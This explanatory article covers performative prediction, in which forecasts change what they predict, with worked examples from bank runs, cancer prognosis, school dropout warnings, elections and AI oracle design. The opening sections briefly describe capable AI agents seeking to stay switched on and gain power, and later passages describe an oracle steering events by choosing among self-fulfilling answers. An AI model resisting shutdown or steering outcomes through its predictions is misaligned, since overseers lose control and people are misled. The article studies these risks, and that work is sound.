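# AI predictors whose answers change the outcome: can their advice stay true once people act on it?

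## What happens when people act on a prediction about themselves?

A forecast about a group of people can change what they do once they have read it. In the usual example, an economist publishes a forecast that a certain bank will soon collapse, its depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank runs out of cash and collapses. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, describes a version in which the forecast comes true even though the economist's theories were worthless and the bank would have been fine if the economist had said nothing.

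Machine learning researchers now use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts because people respond to it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces social scientists' debate about such predictions back to Morgenstern in 1928 and Merton in 1948. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and gives some everyday examples. A navigation system sends drivers leaving a concert down a small road because it looks fastest, and the road jams. A lender's model rates a customer at high risk of default, so the lender charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

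The problem has taken on a new importance because some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that only predict.

### Why build an AI that only answers questions?

The leading AI companies are putting more and more of their effort into agents, which plan and act towards goals on their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is dangerous. Staying switched on and gaining power usually help an agent achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, so a very capable agent may come to seek both. Developers do not yet know how to set goals that reliably rule this out.

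A predictor outputs probabilities or forecasts and takes no other action. The literature calls it an oracle when people ask it questions and may act on its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea early on in *Thinking inside the box* and warned that even such a narrow system presents considerable challenges. The most developed version today is the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make its central claim, that honestly predicting what agents will do is different from being an agent that chooses its predictions for their effects.

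Such a system would have three main uses. It could advise people who then decide for themselves, such as scientists choosing which hypothesis to test. It could forecast the effects of a plan before anyone adopts it. It could also check another AI's proposed actions by estimating the probability that each would cause harm, and a guardrail would block the action if that probability was too high.

The predictor takes no action in any of these cases, but its prediction affects what happens next. Scientists drop the experiment with the poor forecast, a government shelves the plan, and the guardrail blocks the action, so the harm the predictor warned of doesn't occur. Bengio and colleagues raise the case of election forecasts that influence the election. Taking away a system's ability to act removes many of its ways of affecting the world, but it can still influence people's decisions, which is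 what they wanted it for.

### The bank run in numbers

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turn the bank story into a small piece of mathematics. A newspaper's AI announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, and their decisions settle the real probability of a run, f(p). The function f is the reaction curve. In this example it is

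f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Suppose the AI announces a 30% chance of a run. The three brackets are then 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6. Their product is 0.036, and 1.5 times that is 0.054, so the real chance of a run is 0.3 − 0.054, or 24.6%. The forecast is too high because depositors react more calmly than it warrants. If the AI announces 70% instead, the forecast is too low because depositors overreact.

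| Announced chance of a run | Real chance once depositors have read it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

At 10%, 60% and 90%, one of the brackets is zero, so the correction vanishes and the real chance equals the announced one. These answers are self-consistent, meaning that f(p) = p and they are still right after people have reacted. Mathematicians call them fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues made up the curve for illustration, and they assume that the AI knows it but the people asking the question do not. In this example, "How likely is a run?" has three correct answers, and before the AI gives one, nothing about the bank determines which of them will be the real chance.

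The three answers differ in what happens when a forecaster misses them slightly. If the newspaper announces 30%, works out that the real chance is now 24.6%, announces that, and keeps correcting itself, its next announcements are 19.5%, 15.5%, 12.7% and 11.2%, closing in on 10%. Starting from 70%, the announcements climb more slowly, to 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and after ten corrections they have reached 88% on the way to 90%. The answer of 60% is a tipping point, because a newspaper that starts at 59% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 61% drifts up to 90%.

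The slope of the curve at each answer explains this. Near 10% the slope is 0.4, so each correction shrinks a small error to 40% of its size. Near 90% it is 0.64, so errors also shrink. Near 60% it is 1.225, so each correction makes the error about a fifth larger. This assumes that depositors react to each new figure as if it were the first they had seen, which is hardly true of people who have already emptied their accounts. A predictor could still run the corrections privately before publishing anything, and its final answer would depend on its starting figure.

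### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and self-consistent

A prediction is self-fulfilling if announcing it makes the predicted event more likely than saying nothing would, and self-defeating if announcing it makes the event less likely. A prediction is self-consistent if the announced figure matches the actual figure after the announcement, whether or not the announcement changed it.

The bank shows how the ideas come apart. Suppose that with no announcement at all the chance of a run would have been 5%. Announcing 30% lifts it to 24.6%, so the forecast is self-fulfilling, and it is also wrong. Had the chance under silence been 40%, the very same announcement would have been self-defeating. The lender's model can go wrong in this way too. Its warning raises the customer's risk of default, and if the risk rises past the figure that the model gave, a self-fulfilling forecast has turned out too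 low. (Some writers, Oesterheld and colleagues among them, use "self-fulfilling" for what is here called self-consistent.)

These definitions use probabilities, so they cover cases that older definitions miss. The older ones called a prediction reflexive only if announcing it was enough to decide the outcome. In an example from Kopec, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and ten more voters will each toss a coin to choose. If nobody publishes a forecast, Jones wins only if all ten tosses go his way, a chance of 1 in 1,024. But if an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Jones then leads by nine, and Smith wins only if all ten tosses go his way. The broadcast raises Jones's chance of winning from less than 0.1% to more than 99.9%, but the older definitions would not count the prediction as reflexive because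 Smith could still win.

### Calibration and scoring

A common test of a predictor is calibration, which means that events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Calibration is measured across many forecasts, so errors can cancel. If a predictor announces 30% for two groups with the same number of banks, and the real chances turn out to be 20% in one group and 40% in the other, it passes the test even though every forecast is wrong.

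*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) studies models that doctors use to decide on treatment. It proves, for a simple setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions. If 30% of a group had the outcome under the old treatment, and 30% still have it when doctors follow the model, then following the model changed nothing for that group. So an oracle whose answers change outcomes, and are right once people have read them, should look miscalibrated on records from before anyone consulted it.

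The other common tool is a scoring rule, which sets the payment for a forecast based on what then happens. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting their true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

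Take rain, which no forecast can influence, and a forecaster who believes that the chance is 70%. If she says 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she expects 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse. In general, if she believes q and reports r, her expected score is

(r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first part depends on what the weather forecaster reports, and it is smallest when r equals q. She can't change the second part, which measures how uncertain the weather is, so she does best by reporting honestly. Honesty isn't guaranteed to be best for someone forecasting bank runs, because her report also changes q.

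### Seeing an answer and setting one

The phrase "the chance of a run, given that the answer was 70%" can mean two things. Suppose an analyst who has studied the bank's books answers 70%, and somebody overhears it. The answer is evidence that the books look bad, and it will also cause withdrawals. Now suppose somebody fixes the answer at 70%, whatever the books look like. The answer will still cause withdrawals, but it is not evidence about the books. Statisticians call fixing a value an intervention and mark it with the word "do". The reaction curve describes an intervention, so f(p) is the probability of a run given do(answer = p).

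A system that treats its own choice as evidence of facts it doesn't know can form false beliefs. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game of two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. A model learns from the records of an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens that box, so in the records an opened box always contains the prize. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1 and predicts success with certainty. It would have been just as certain after picking box 2. The correct probability is one half, and the model arrives at it by treating its choice as an intervention, which can change what it expects to happen next but not its beliefs about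 where the prize already was.

An oracle for banks could make the same mistake. If it learned from bank examiners' warnings, it would associate warnings with bad loans. If it then issued its own warning and counted that warning as evidence, it would infer bad loans from its own output alone. Bengio and colleagues therefore require their predictor to treat every released prediction as an intervention, which can change its probabilities for future events but not for past ones. A released answer q passes their test if the predictor still returns q when asked again under the assumption do(answer = q).

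The depositors, by contrast, did not choose the answer and have good reason to take it as evidence about the bank's books, which is largely why it influences them.

### Truth, steering and good outcomes

People who want a trustworthy oracle usually want three things: answers that are true once people have read them, no attempt to steer events, and a good outcome. A system with one of these properties may not have the others.

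Accuracy matters because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, nobody could draw a useful conclusion from an announced probability if it could differ from the real one by any amount. But when an answer can affect the outcome, its coming true is weak evidence that the oracle had good grounds for it. Kopec considers a forecast whose announcement is enough to guarantee the event. The event will then happen whether or not the theory behind the forecast is right, so observing it gives no reason to believe the theory. For the same reason, the economist who ruined the bank cannot cite the ruin in support of his theories. A predictor with great influence could similarly build up a good record by making its own predictions come true.

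Steering means choosing an answer for the sake of its effects, but an answer can have effects without being chosen for them. Heitzig argues that people consult an oracle because they want its answers to influence them, and he does not object to that influence. He worries that an oracle may be free to choose among several answers that would all come true. For example, an oracle with a stake in the bank's failure could steer truthfully by announcing a 90% chance of a run when 10% would also have come true. An oracle can also give a false answer without steering. Suppose again that the chance of a run is 5% if the oracle says nothing, and that it reports this figure without considering how readers will react. The answer becomes false once they read it, because announcing 5% raises the real chance to 8.5%.

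A prediction can be accurate and still lead to a bad outcome. Announcing a 10% chance of a bank run and announcing a 90% chance are equally truthful, but the second makes a run nine times as likely. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical case built on realistic assumptions. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These patients now die sooner than they would have, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, and the model still separates long survivors from short ones as well as before or better. An auditor who checked only that ability would call the project a success. In numerical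 experiments, the researchers also found that this kind of harm can occur without extreme assumptions about how well treatments work.

People may also make a prediction in order to prevent it from coming true. Some American school districts, in an example that Kehrenberg and colleagues take from earlier work, predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give those students extra help. If the districts graded the model on accuracy alone, its score would be lower for every student who graduated because of that help.

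## How much do people change their behaviour when shown a prediction?

The bank's reaction curve is made up. To measure a real one, researchers would randomly assign similar groups to hear different probabilities, then compare what happens. Without random assignment, a forecast would also be evidence about the outcome, like the answer from the analyst who had studied the bank's books.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe a well-known school experiment, published in 1968, that came close to this design. Researchers gave the children of an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it could identify children who were about to "bloom". They then named about 20% of the children as bloomers. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more IQ points than their classmates. Because the children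 were picked at random, the forecast itself must have caused the difference, presumably by changing how teachers treated them. King and Mertens note that a later review warns against overstating the size of such effects. The experiment also compared only one hopeful forecast with no forecast, so it can't show how the outcome would vary with different forecasts.

### Giving up a dollar because an AI has predicted you

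*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,305 people, adapted from Newcomb's paradox. In the main version, participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants did not learn the prediction or how accurate the AI was, and the instructions made clear that their choice could not change what was in the box.

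Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B holds. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may expect $3 if they take only Box B and $1 in total if they take both, because they treat their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted earlier. Naito and Shirado do not call this reasoning irrational, and if the predictor were accurate enough, people who took only Box B would earn more on average.

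The predictions were fake. In the first study, for example, the program always "predicted" that the participant would take only Box B. The control groups faced the same boxes but were told that a random device had determined the contents.

| Study | People | Who or what settled the outcome | Gave up the sure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Random wheel | 26% |
| | | AI | 41% |
| 2 | 601 | Random generator | 15.3% |
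| | | AI, without a conversation first | 45% |
| | | AI, after a conversation | 42% |
| 3 | 303 | No predictor | 10.6% |
| | | AI | 26.7% |
| | | Human expert | 36.6% |

Study 3 used imagined situations, and all participants received the same pay. In one situation, a job-seeker has finished interviewing at a firm that makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The firm has already made its decision, and the job-seeker must choose whether to accept an interview with a rival.

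Participants were randomly assigned to the different versions, so these differences are causal. Across the first two studies, the AI story multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). In Study 2, a chatbot spent eight exchanges building a personality profile of the participant, then claimed to know what they would do next. This conversation was designed to impress participants, but it made no detectable difference. In Study 3, human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI, so the reaction isn't specific to machines.

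It is less clear why people gave up the dollar. In Study 2, participants who faced the AI guessed on average that it would match their choice about 62 times in 100, and the guesses were similar whether they took one box or both. With these payoffs, even someone who treats their own choice as evidence should take both boxes unless they think the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and the average guess was below that. Some participants said they were trying to outwit the AI. They expected it to predict the cautious choice of both boxes, so they took only Box B, which would have been empty if they were right. Naito and Shirado write that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their behaviour, but that figure includes the people who were trying to outwit it and others who might have taken only Box B with a random device too.

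### Five rounds of the same prediction

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted and what they had won. For 100 of them the AI predicted "only Box B" every time, and for the other 101 it predicted "both" every time. Nobody told the participants that the prediction was fixed.

About half of each group took only Box B at first. In the group where the AI kept predicting this choice, the share hardly changed. In the other group, it fell to 30.6% by the last round, so the AI's prediction of "both" was then right for 69.4% of that group. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The AI gave each person the same prediction in every round, so its accuracy rose because people changed their choices, although the accuracy figures alone could suggest that it was learning about its users.

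This result has a simpler explanation than the self-fulfilling prophecy Naito and Shirado describe. When the AI always predicted "both", Box B was always empty, so people won nothing by taking only Box B and a dollar by taking both. They had good reason to switch to both even if they ignored the prediction. Because chance decided who faced which policy, the experiment does show that the AI's fixed policy changed behaviour, but it doesn't separate the influence of the predictions from that of the money. A third group with an empty Box B and no predictor would have helped to do so.

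The researchers also point out that 30.6% is still twice the 15.3% who took only Box B when a random generator filled it. This comparison is weaker because the 15.3% comes from a different experiment in which people chose only once.

The first three studies show that believing in a predictor can change what people do, by 15 to 30 percentage points when the predictor is an AI. They don't measure the slope of a reaction curve, because participants never saw a probability, or any prediction at all before choosing. People who consult an oracle read its answer before they act. The stakes were a few dollars at most, and the AI had no track record. Naito and Shirado suggest that a system with proven accuracy might provoke stronger reactions.

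### When a prognosis decides the treatment

A hospital can write a prediction into its treatment rules, so that the prediction affects care without anybody having to be persuaded. In the earlier cancer example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, the hospital does this by reserving radiotherapy for the patients expected to live longest. Their example includes no survival figures, so the numbers here are made up.

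Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, 100 have fast-growing ones, and the hospital has always given everyone radiotherapy. In the slow group, 60 patients survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive with it, but only 20 would survive without it. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts 60% survival for the slow group and 40% for the fast group. The hospital then limits radiotherapy to patients with a predicted survival above 50%. The fast group no longer gets radiotherapy, and 20 more of these patients die within six months.

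Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, with only two groups of patients, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the group with the better forecast and the share of deaths in the group with the worse one.

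| | Survivors, slow group | Survivors, fast group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only the slow group treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The model's score improves because more patients in the fast group die. A check of calibration would raise the alarm, since the model predicted 40% survival for that group and only 20% survived. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model on the new records, the model will predict 20%, the hospital will go on withholding treatment, and 20% will survive. That forecast is self-consistent. It is also the only self-consistent forecast for these patients, because any figure above 50% would get them treated, and then 40% would survive. The new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so they can't reveal that radiotherapy would double the survival rate. (Guardrails that block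 an AI's actions lose evidence in the same way.)

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with ECMO, a scarce form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Survival among these patients may then get worse, and the hospital won't find out if ECMO improves enough to help them.

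A falling score can be equally misleading. Suppose 100 people have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. Doctors use a model to find the first group and give them a drug that cuts their risk to 15%. This prevents 25 heart attacks, but the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work through four simple cases. Doctors start by treating either everyone or no one, then use the model to treat either only the high-risk patients or only the low-risk ones. A rising AUC means harm in two of the cases and benefit in the other two.

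In some of the researchers' simulations, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients were harmed, even when the treatment helped on average. These results come from mathematics and simulation, not patient data, so they don't show how often prognoses are self-fulfilling in practice.

Hospital records alone can't easily settle the question. If doctors withdraw treatment after a bad prognosis and the patient dies, the prognosis may have caused the death, or the patient might have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes these cases, calling the prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Those patients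 may have been unusual, though, since their doctors presumably saw some reason to continue. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives a prediction model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients, which would identify the causal effect of using the model.

### Risk scores in public services

Predictions can also change what gets recorded. King and Mertens describe software that police use to predict where crime will occur. If the police send more patrols to an area, they record more crime there, even if the amount of crime hasn't changed. The forecast then looks right in the data people would use to check it. King and Mertens argue that this mechanism exists but don't estimate the size of its effect.

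From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Almost 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate and fewer than 70% of those labelled high. The system could therefore sort students by risk, but these figures don't measure the effect of the labels.

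Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to separate the two. The system labelled students high risk if their predicted chance of graduating was just below a cutoff of about 75.5%, and moderate risk if it was just above. Students very close to the cutoff are nearly identical except for the label, so a sudden jump in graduation rates there can be attributed to the label, as long as nothing else that affects graduation changes abruptly at the same point. The result applies only to students near the cutoff.

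| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates are in the direction the state wanted, towards more labelled students graduating, which would make the warning self-defeating. An effect of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The analysis covered only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, so the uncertainty isn't simply due to schools that never looked.

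The larger estimate converts to a slope of roughly −0.4, with a confidence interval from about −0.9 to +0.15. This assumes that school staff read "high risk" as a 30% chance of not graduating on time and "moderate risk" as 17%, in line with the average results for the two groups. Changing the label from moderate to high then raises the announced risk by 13 points and lowers the real risk by 4.8 points. For comparison, the slopes at the bank's three self-consistent answers were between 0.4 and 1.2.

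The system's scores were also far too pessimistic. For example, white students with a predicted graduation chance of around 35% graduated about 80% of the time. The effect of the warnings, as measured near the cutoff, is much too small to explain this 45-point gap. The study's design can't rule out that warnings worked better for students at greater risk, but the model may simply have been badly calibrated.

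One likely reason for the weak effect is that a warning helps a student only if somebody acts on it. The state recommended that schools look at high-risk students first. However, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response.

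Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere also found little effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, in which roughly half the schools were randomly assigned an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. These trials do identify the causal effect of giving a school such a system, but they were too short to follow most students to graduation.

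### Published odds in elections and markets

Prediction markets let people bet on events, and the prices serve as public estimates of how likely those events are. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that these prices can coordinate the behaviour of donors, journalists and party leaders. A donor who privately thinks a candidate is finished may do nothing until they see from a published price that others think so too.

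The paper's main example is the 2024 American presidential election. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that Joe Biden would withdraw reportedly rose from about 19% before his June debate with Donald Trump to about 50% the next day. He withdrew in July. The debate itself alarmed donors and party leaders, who might have acted the same way without the market, so it is unclear whether the odds helped to push him out.

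Nechepurenko also compares how long different price movements lasted. Trump's price rose by 11 points after the debate, but four hours later it was only 2 points above where it had started. After the July assassination attempt, it also rose by 11 points and stayed there. Nechepurenko predicts that the lasting rise would have influenced donors and the media more, but doesn't measure whether it did. Nechepurenko says the test is whether the outcome changes when the price does (the slope of the reaction curve), not just whether the price moved. The paper's data don't identify that effect.

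Nechepurenko expects any influence to come mainly through political insiders, and only rarely through direct effects on ordinary voters. The paper also cites Rothschild and Malhotra's earlier finding that the effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed, depend on context and are often overstated.

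## Is there always an answer that stays true once it is announced?

Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped found game theory, argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible. People react to a public forecast, and their reactions can make it false. If the forecaster allows for this and publishes a corrected figure, people can react to the correction too. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's escape from Professor Moriarty on the train to Dover. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should stay on, and the reasoning never reaches a final answer.

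The argument also mattered outside economics. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) recounts that some critics used self-defeating predictions to argue that social science is fundamentally different from physics, where publishing a prediction doesn't affect whether an eclipse happens.

Two replies to Morgenstern appeared a generation later, in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public prediction could prove correct if people believed it. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which can win votes for the leader (a bandwagon effect) or for the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, explains that both replies used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be right.

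### Why a smooth reaction always leaves a correct answer

For a single event, at least one announced probability stays true if the reaction curve is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the real probability jump. The proof uses the gap f(p) − p, which is the real probability minus the announced one. The gap can't be negative when the forecaster announces 0%, because no probability is below 0%, and it can't be positive when she announces 100%. As the announcement rises from 0% to 100%, the gap moves without jumps from zero or above to zero or below, so it must equal zero somewhere. At that point f(p) = p, and on a graph the reaction curve meets the diagonal line on which the announced and real probabilities are equal.

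For the bank, announcing 0% would be 8.1 points too low and announcing 100% would be 5.4 points too high, so at least one answer in between must be right.

The proof also covers self-defeating forecasts. Suppose a bridge has an 80% chance of a traffic jam if the local radio station says nothing. For every 10 points of risk that the station announces, enough drivers stay away to lower the real risk by 6 points, so f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the station announces 80%, the real chance drops to 32%, which is the kind of failure Morgenstern had in mind. A forecast of 50% is also self-defeating, because announcing it lowers the risk, but it is correct because the risk falls to 50%. No other forecast is correct, since a curve that slopes downwards can cross the diagonal only once.

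With more than two possible outcomes, proving that some forecast stays true requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In an election with three candidates, a forecast is three probabilities that add up to 100%. The possible forecasts form a triangle, with a corner for each candidate's certain victory. The voters' reaction maps each forecast to the candidates' real chances once it is announced, which are also a point in the triangle. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous function that maps a closed, bounded and convex set into itself must leave at least one point where it was. Such a set includes its edges, has a finite size and contains the straight line between any two of its points. The triangle meets these conditions, so if the voters' reaction is continuous, at least one forecast stays true after they have read it. The same holds for any finite number of outcomes.

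The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but gives no practical way to find one. The guarantee can also fail in more detailed models. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole market economy under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

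Another difficulty is that people come in whole numbers, so their reactions are never perfectly continuous. Suppose 1,000 supporters of a candidate each stay at home if her forecast share of the vote exceeds some personal limit. As the forecast rises, her real share falls in steps, and one step might skip the point where the two would be equal. If no step is larger than a tenth of a percentage point, some forecast will still come within a tenth of a point of the truth. A large step is more serious because it could leave every forecast far from the truth.

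### A policy that switches at 50%

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which policy makers impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. The actual chance of an outbreak therefore makes the largest possible jump, from 100% to 0%, when the forecast rises above 50%.

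| Announced chance of an outbreak | Response | Real chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing | 100% |
| 50% | Nothing | 100% |
| 51% | Social distancing | 0% |
| 100% | Social distancing | 0% |

No announced number matches the real chance, and even the best ones are wrong by 50 points.

A less abrupt policy would restore a correct answer, but not a very useful one. Suppose the policy makers' limit could lie anywhere between 45% and 55%, with every value equally likely. The real chance of an outbreak then falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises through that range, and a forecast of 50% is self-consistent. But the chance falls so steeply that a forecast of 51% leads to a real chance of only 40%. If the forecaster then announces 40%, the real chance becomes 100%, and if she announces that, it becomes 0%. If she keeps correcting her forecast this way, it will alternate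 between 0% and 100%.

A jump in the reaction curve can remove every correct answer only if it is downward, meaning that a slightly higher forecast makes the event much less likely. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. An upward jump can't take it from above the diagonal to below, so a curve with only upward jumps must meet the diagonal somewhere. This is why the hospital that gave radiotherapy only to patients with a predicted survival above 50% still had a self-consistent forecast of 20% for patients with fast-growing tumours.

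Warning systems often produce downward jumps because people intervene when a forecast is bad enough. Suppose a school helps every student whose forecast chance of graduating is below 75.5%, the approximate cutoff for Wisconsin's high-risk label. One student has a 74% chance without help and a 79% chance with it. If the forecast is 74%, the school helps and the chance rises to 79%. If the forecast is 79%, the school doesn't help and the chance stays at 74%. The most accurate possible forecast is 75.5%, which is 1.5 points too high. This problem affects only students whose chances with and without help lie on opposite sides of the cutoff, and the unavoidable error is at most half the effect of the help. The epidemic example is extreme because distancing changes the chance of an outbreak by 100 points.

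In the example, no single number can be a correct public forecast. The forecaster could still be right in private. If she writes down "100%" and shows it to nobody, the policy makers do nothing and the outbreak happens, but her forecast doesn't help them. She could also be right in public by giving separate forecasts for what will happen with and without distancing, as Boeken and colleagues propose.

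### Letting chance choose the forecast

Perdomo proves that a forecaster who randomises can pass a wide range of calibration tests no matter how people react, even if their reaction jumps at many points as the forecast changes.

In the epidemic example, the forecaster can toss a coin and announce 50% for heads and 50.1% for tails. If the forecast is 50%, the policy makers do nothing and an outbreak follows, but if it is 50.1%, they impose distancing and there is no outbreak. Over many epidemics, outbreaks happen about half the time, so an auditor who rounds the forecasts to the nearest whole percent finds nothing wrong.

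An auditor who doesn't round the forecasts will see that an outbreak followed every forecast of 50% and none of the forecasts of 50.1%. Both forecasts are badly miscalibrated under the strict definition. Randomising can't fix this, because the real chance of an outbreak after announcing p is f(p), however p was chosen.

Perdomo's guarantee therefore applies to a chosen set of tests. Each test is a function c that assigns a weight to every combination of a forecast p and known facts x about the case. The auditor calculates the average of

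c(x, p) × (y − p),

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster passes if this average is close to zero for every test in the set. If c is always 1, the test compares the average forecast with how often the event happened. If c is 1 for students at a particular school and 0 for everyone else, it makes the same comparison for that school alone.

For the coin-tossing forecaster, the average is about ¼ × (c(50%) − c(50.1%)). A continuous test gives nearly identical forecasts nearly the same weight, so the average is close to zero. She can bring it as close to zero as she likes by moving her forecasts closer together. An auditor can catch her only with a test that treats 50% and 50.1% very differently.

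Perdomo also shows how to find such forecasts efficiently without knowing the reaction curve. He starts with existing algorithms that pass the tests even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. People reacting to forecasts can't cause more error than such an opponent could. One of these algorithms, K29, keeps a record of its past errors. Before each new forecast, it weights those errors by how similar the old cases and forecasts are to the new ones, and searches for a forecast at which the weighted overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If there is none, it announces 0% or 100%. After many rounds, the forecaster randomly picks one of the rules the algorithm used and applies it to the next case.

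For 100 tests, Perdomo's bound for K29 requires about 177,000 forecasts and outcomes to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every average is within 0.05 of zero. The bound is a worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice. The algorithm learns only by releasing forecasts and observing what happens, so the data must come from real cases. A large school system could supply that many, but major epidemics are far too rare.

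For yes-or-no events, Perdomo shows that a predictor which passes suitable tests is also performatively stable, meaning that no model in a chosen comparison group would have scored better on the data the predictor brought about. Retraining therefore gives no reason to switch to one of those models. Earlier methods for finding stable predictors generally required the reaction curve to be continuous and not too steep, so they did not cover cases such as a school that helps every student below a cutoff.

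### Calibrated and uninformative

A forecast can pass all these tests and still be of little use. In an example from Perdomo, the real chance is one point higher than the announced probability if the announcement is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. As in the epidemic example, no single number is right, but choosing at random between 50% and a slightly higher number passes every continuous test.

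With this mix, the event happens about half the time. The Brier score is about 0.25, the same as for someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin, and the stated probabilities explain none of the variation in outcomes. If the forecaster had announced 0% instead, the event would have happened 1% of the time and her score would have been 0.01. If she had announced 100%, it would have happened 99% of the time and she would also have scored 0.01. The mix passes the tests but has the worst score available, about 25 times that of either alternative, even though each alternative is off by one percentage point.

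Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to both steer outcomes and match them. This is a problem for anyone who wants an oracle because it doesn't steer. A predictor scores better here by making the event almost impossible or almost certain, and neither option scores higher than the other.

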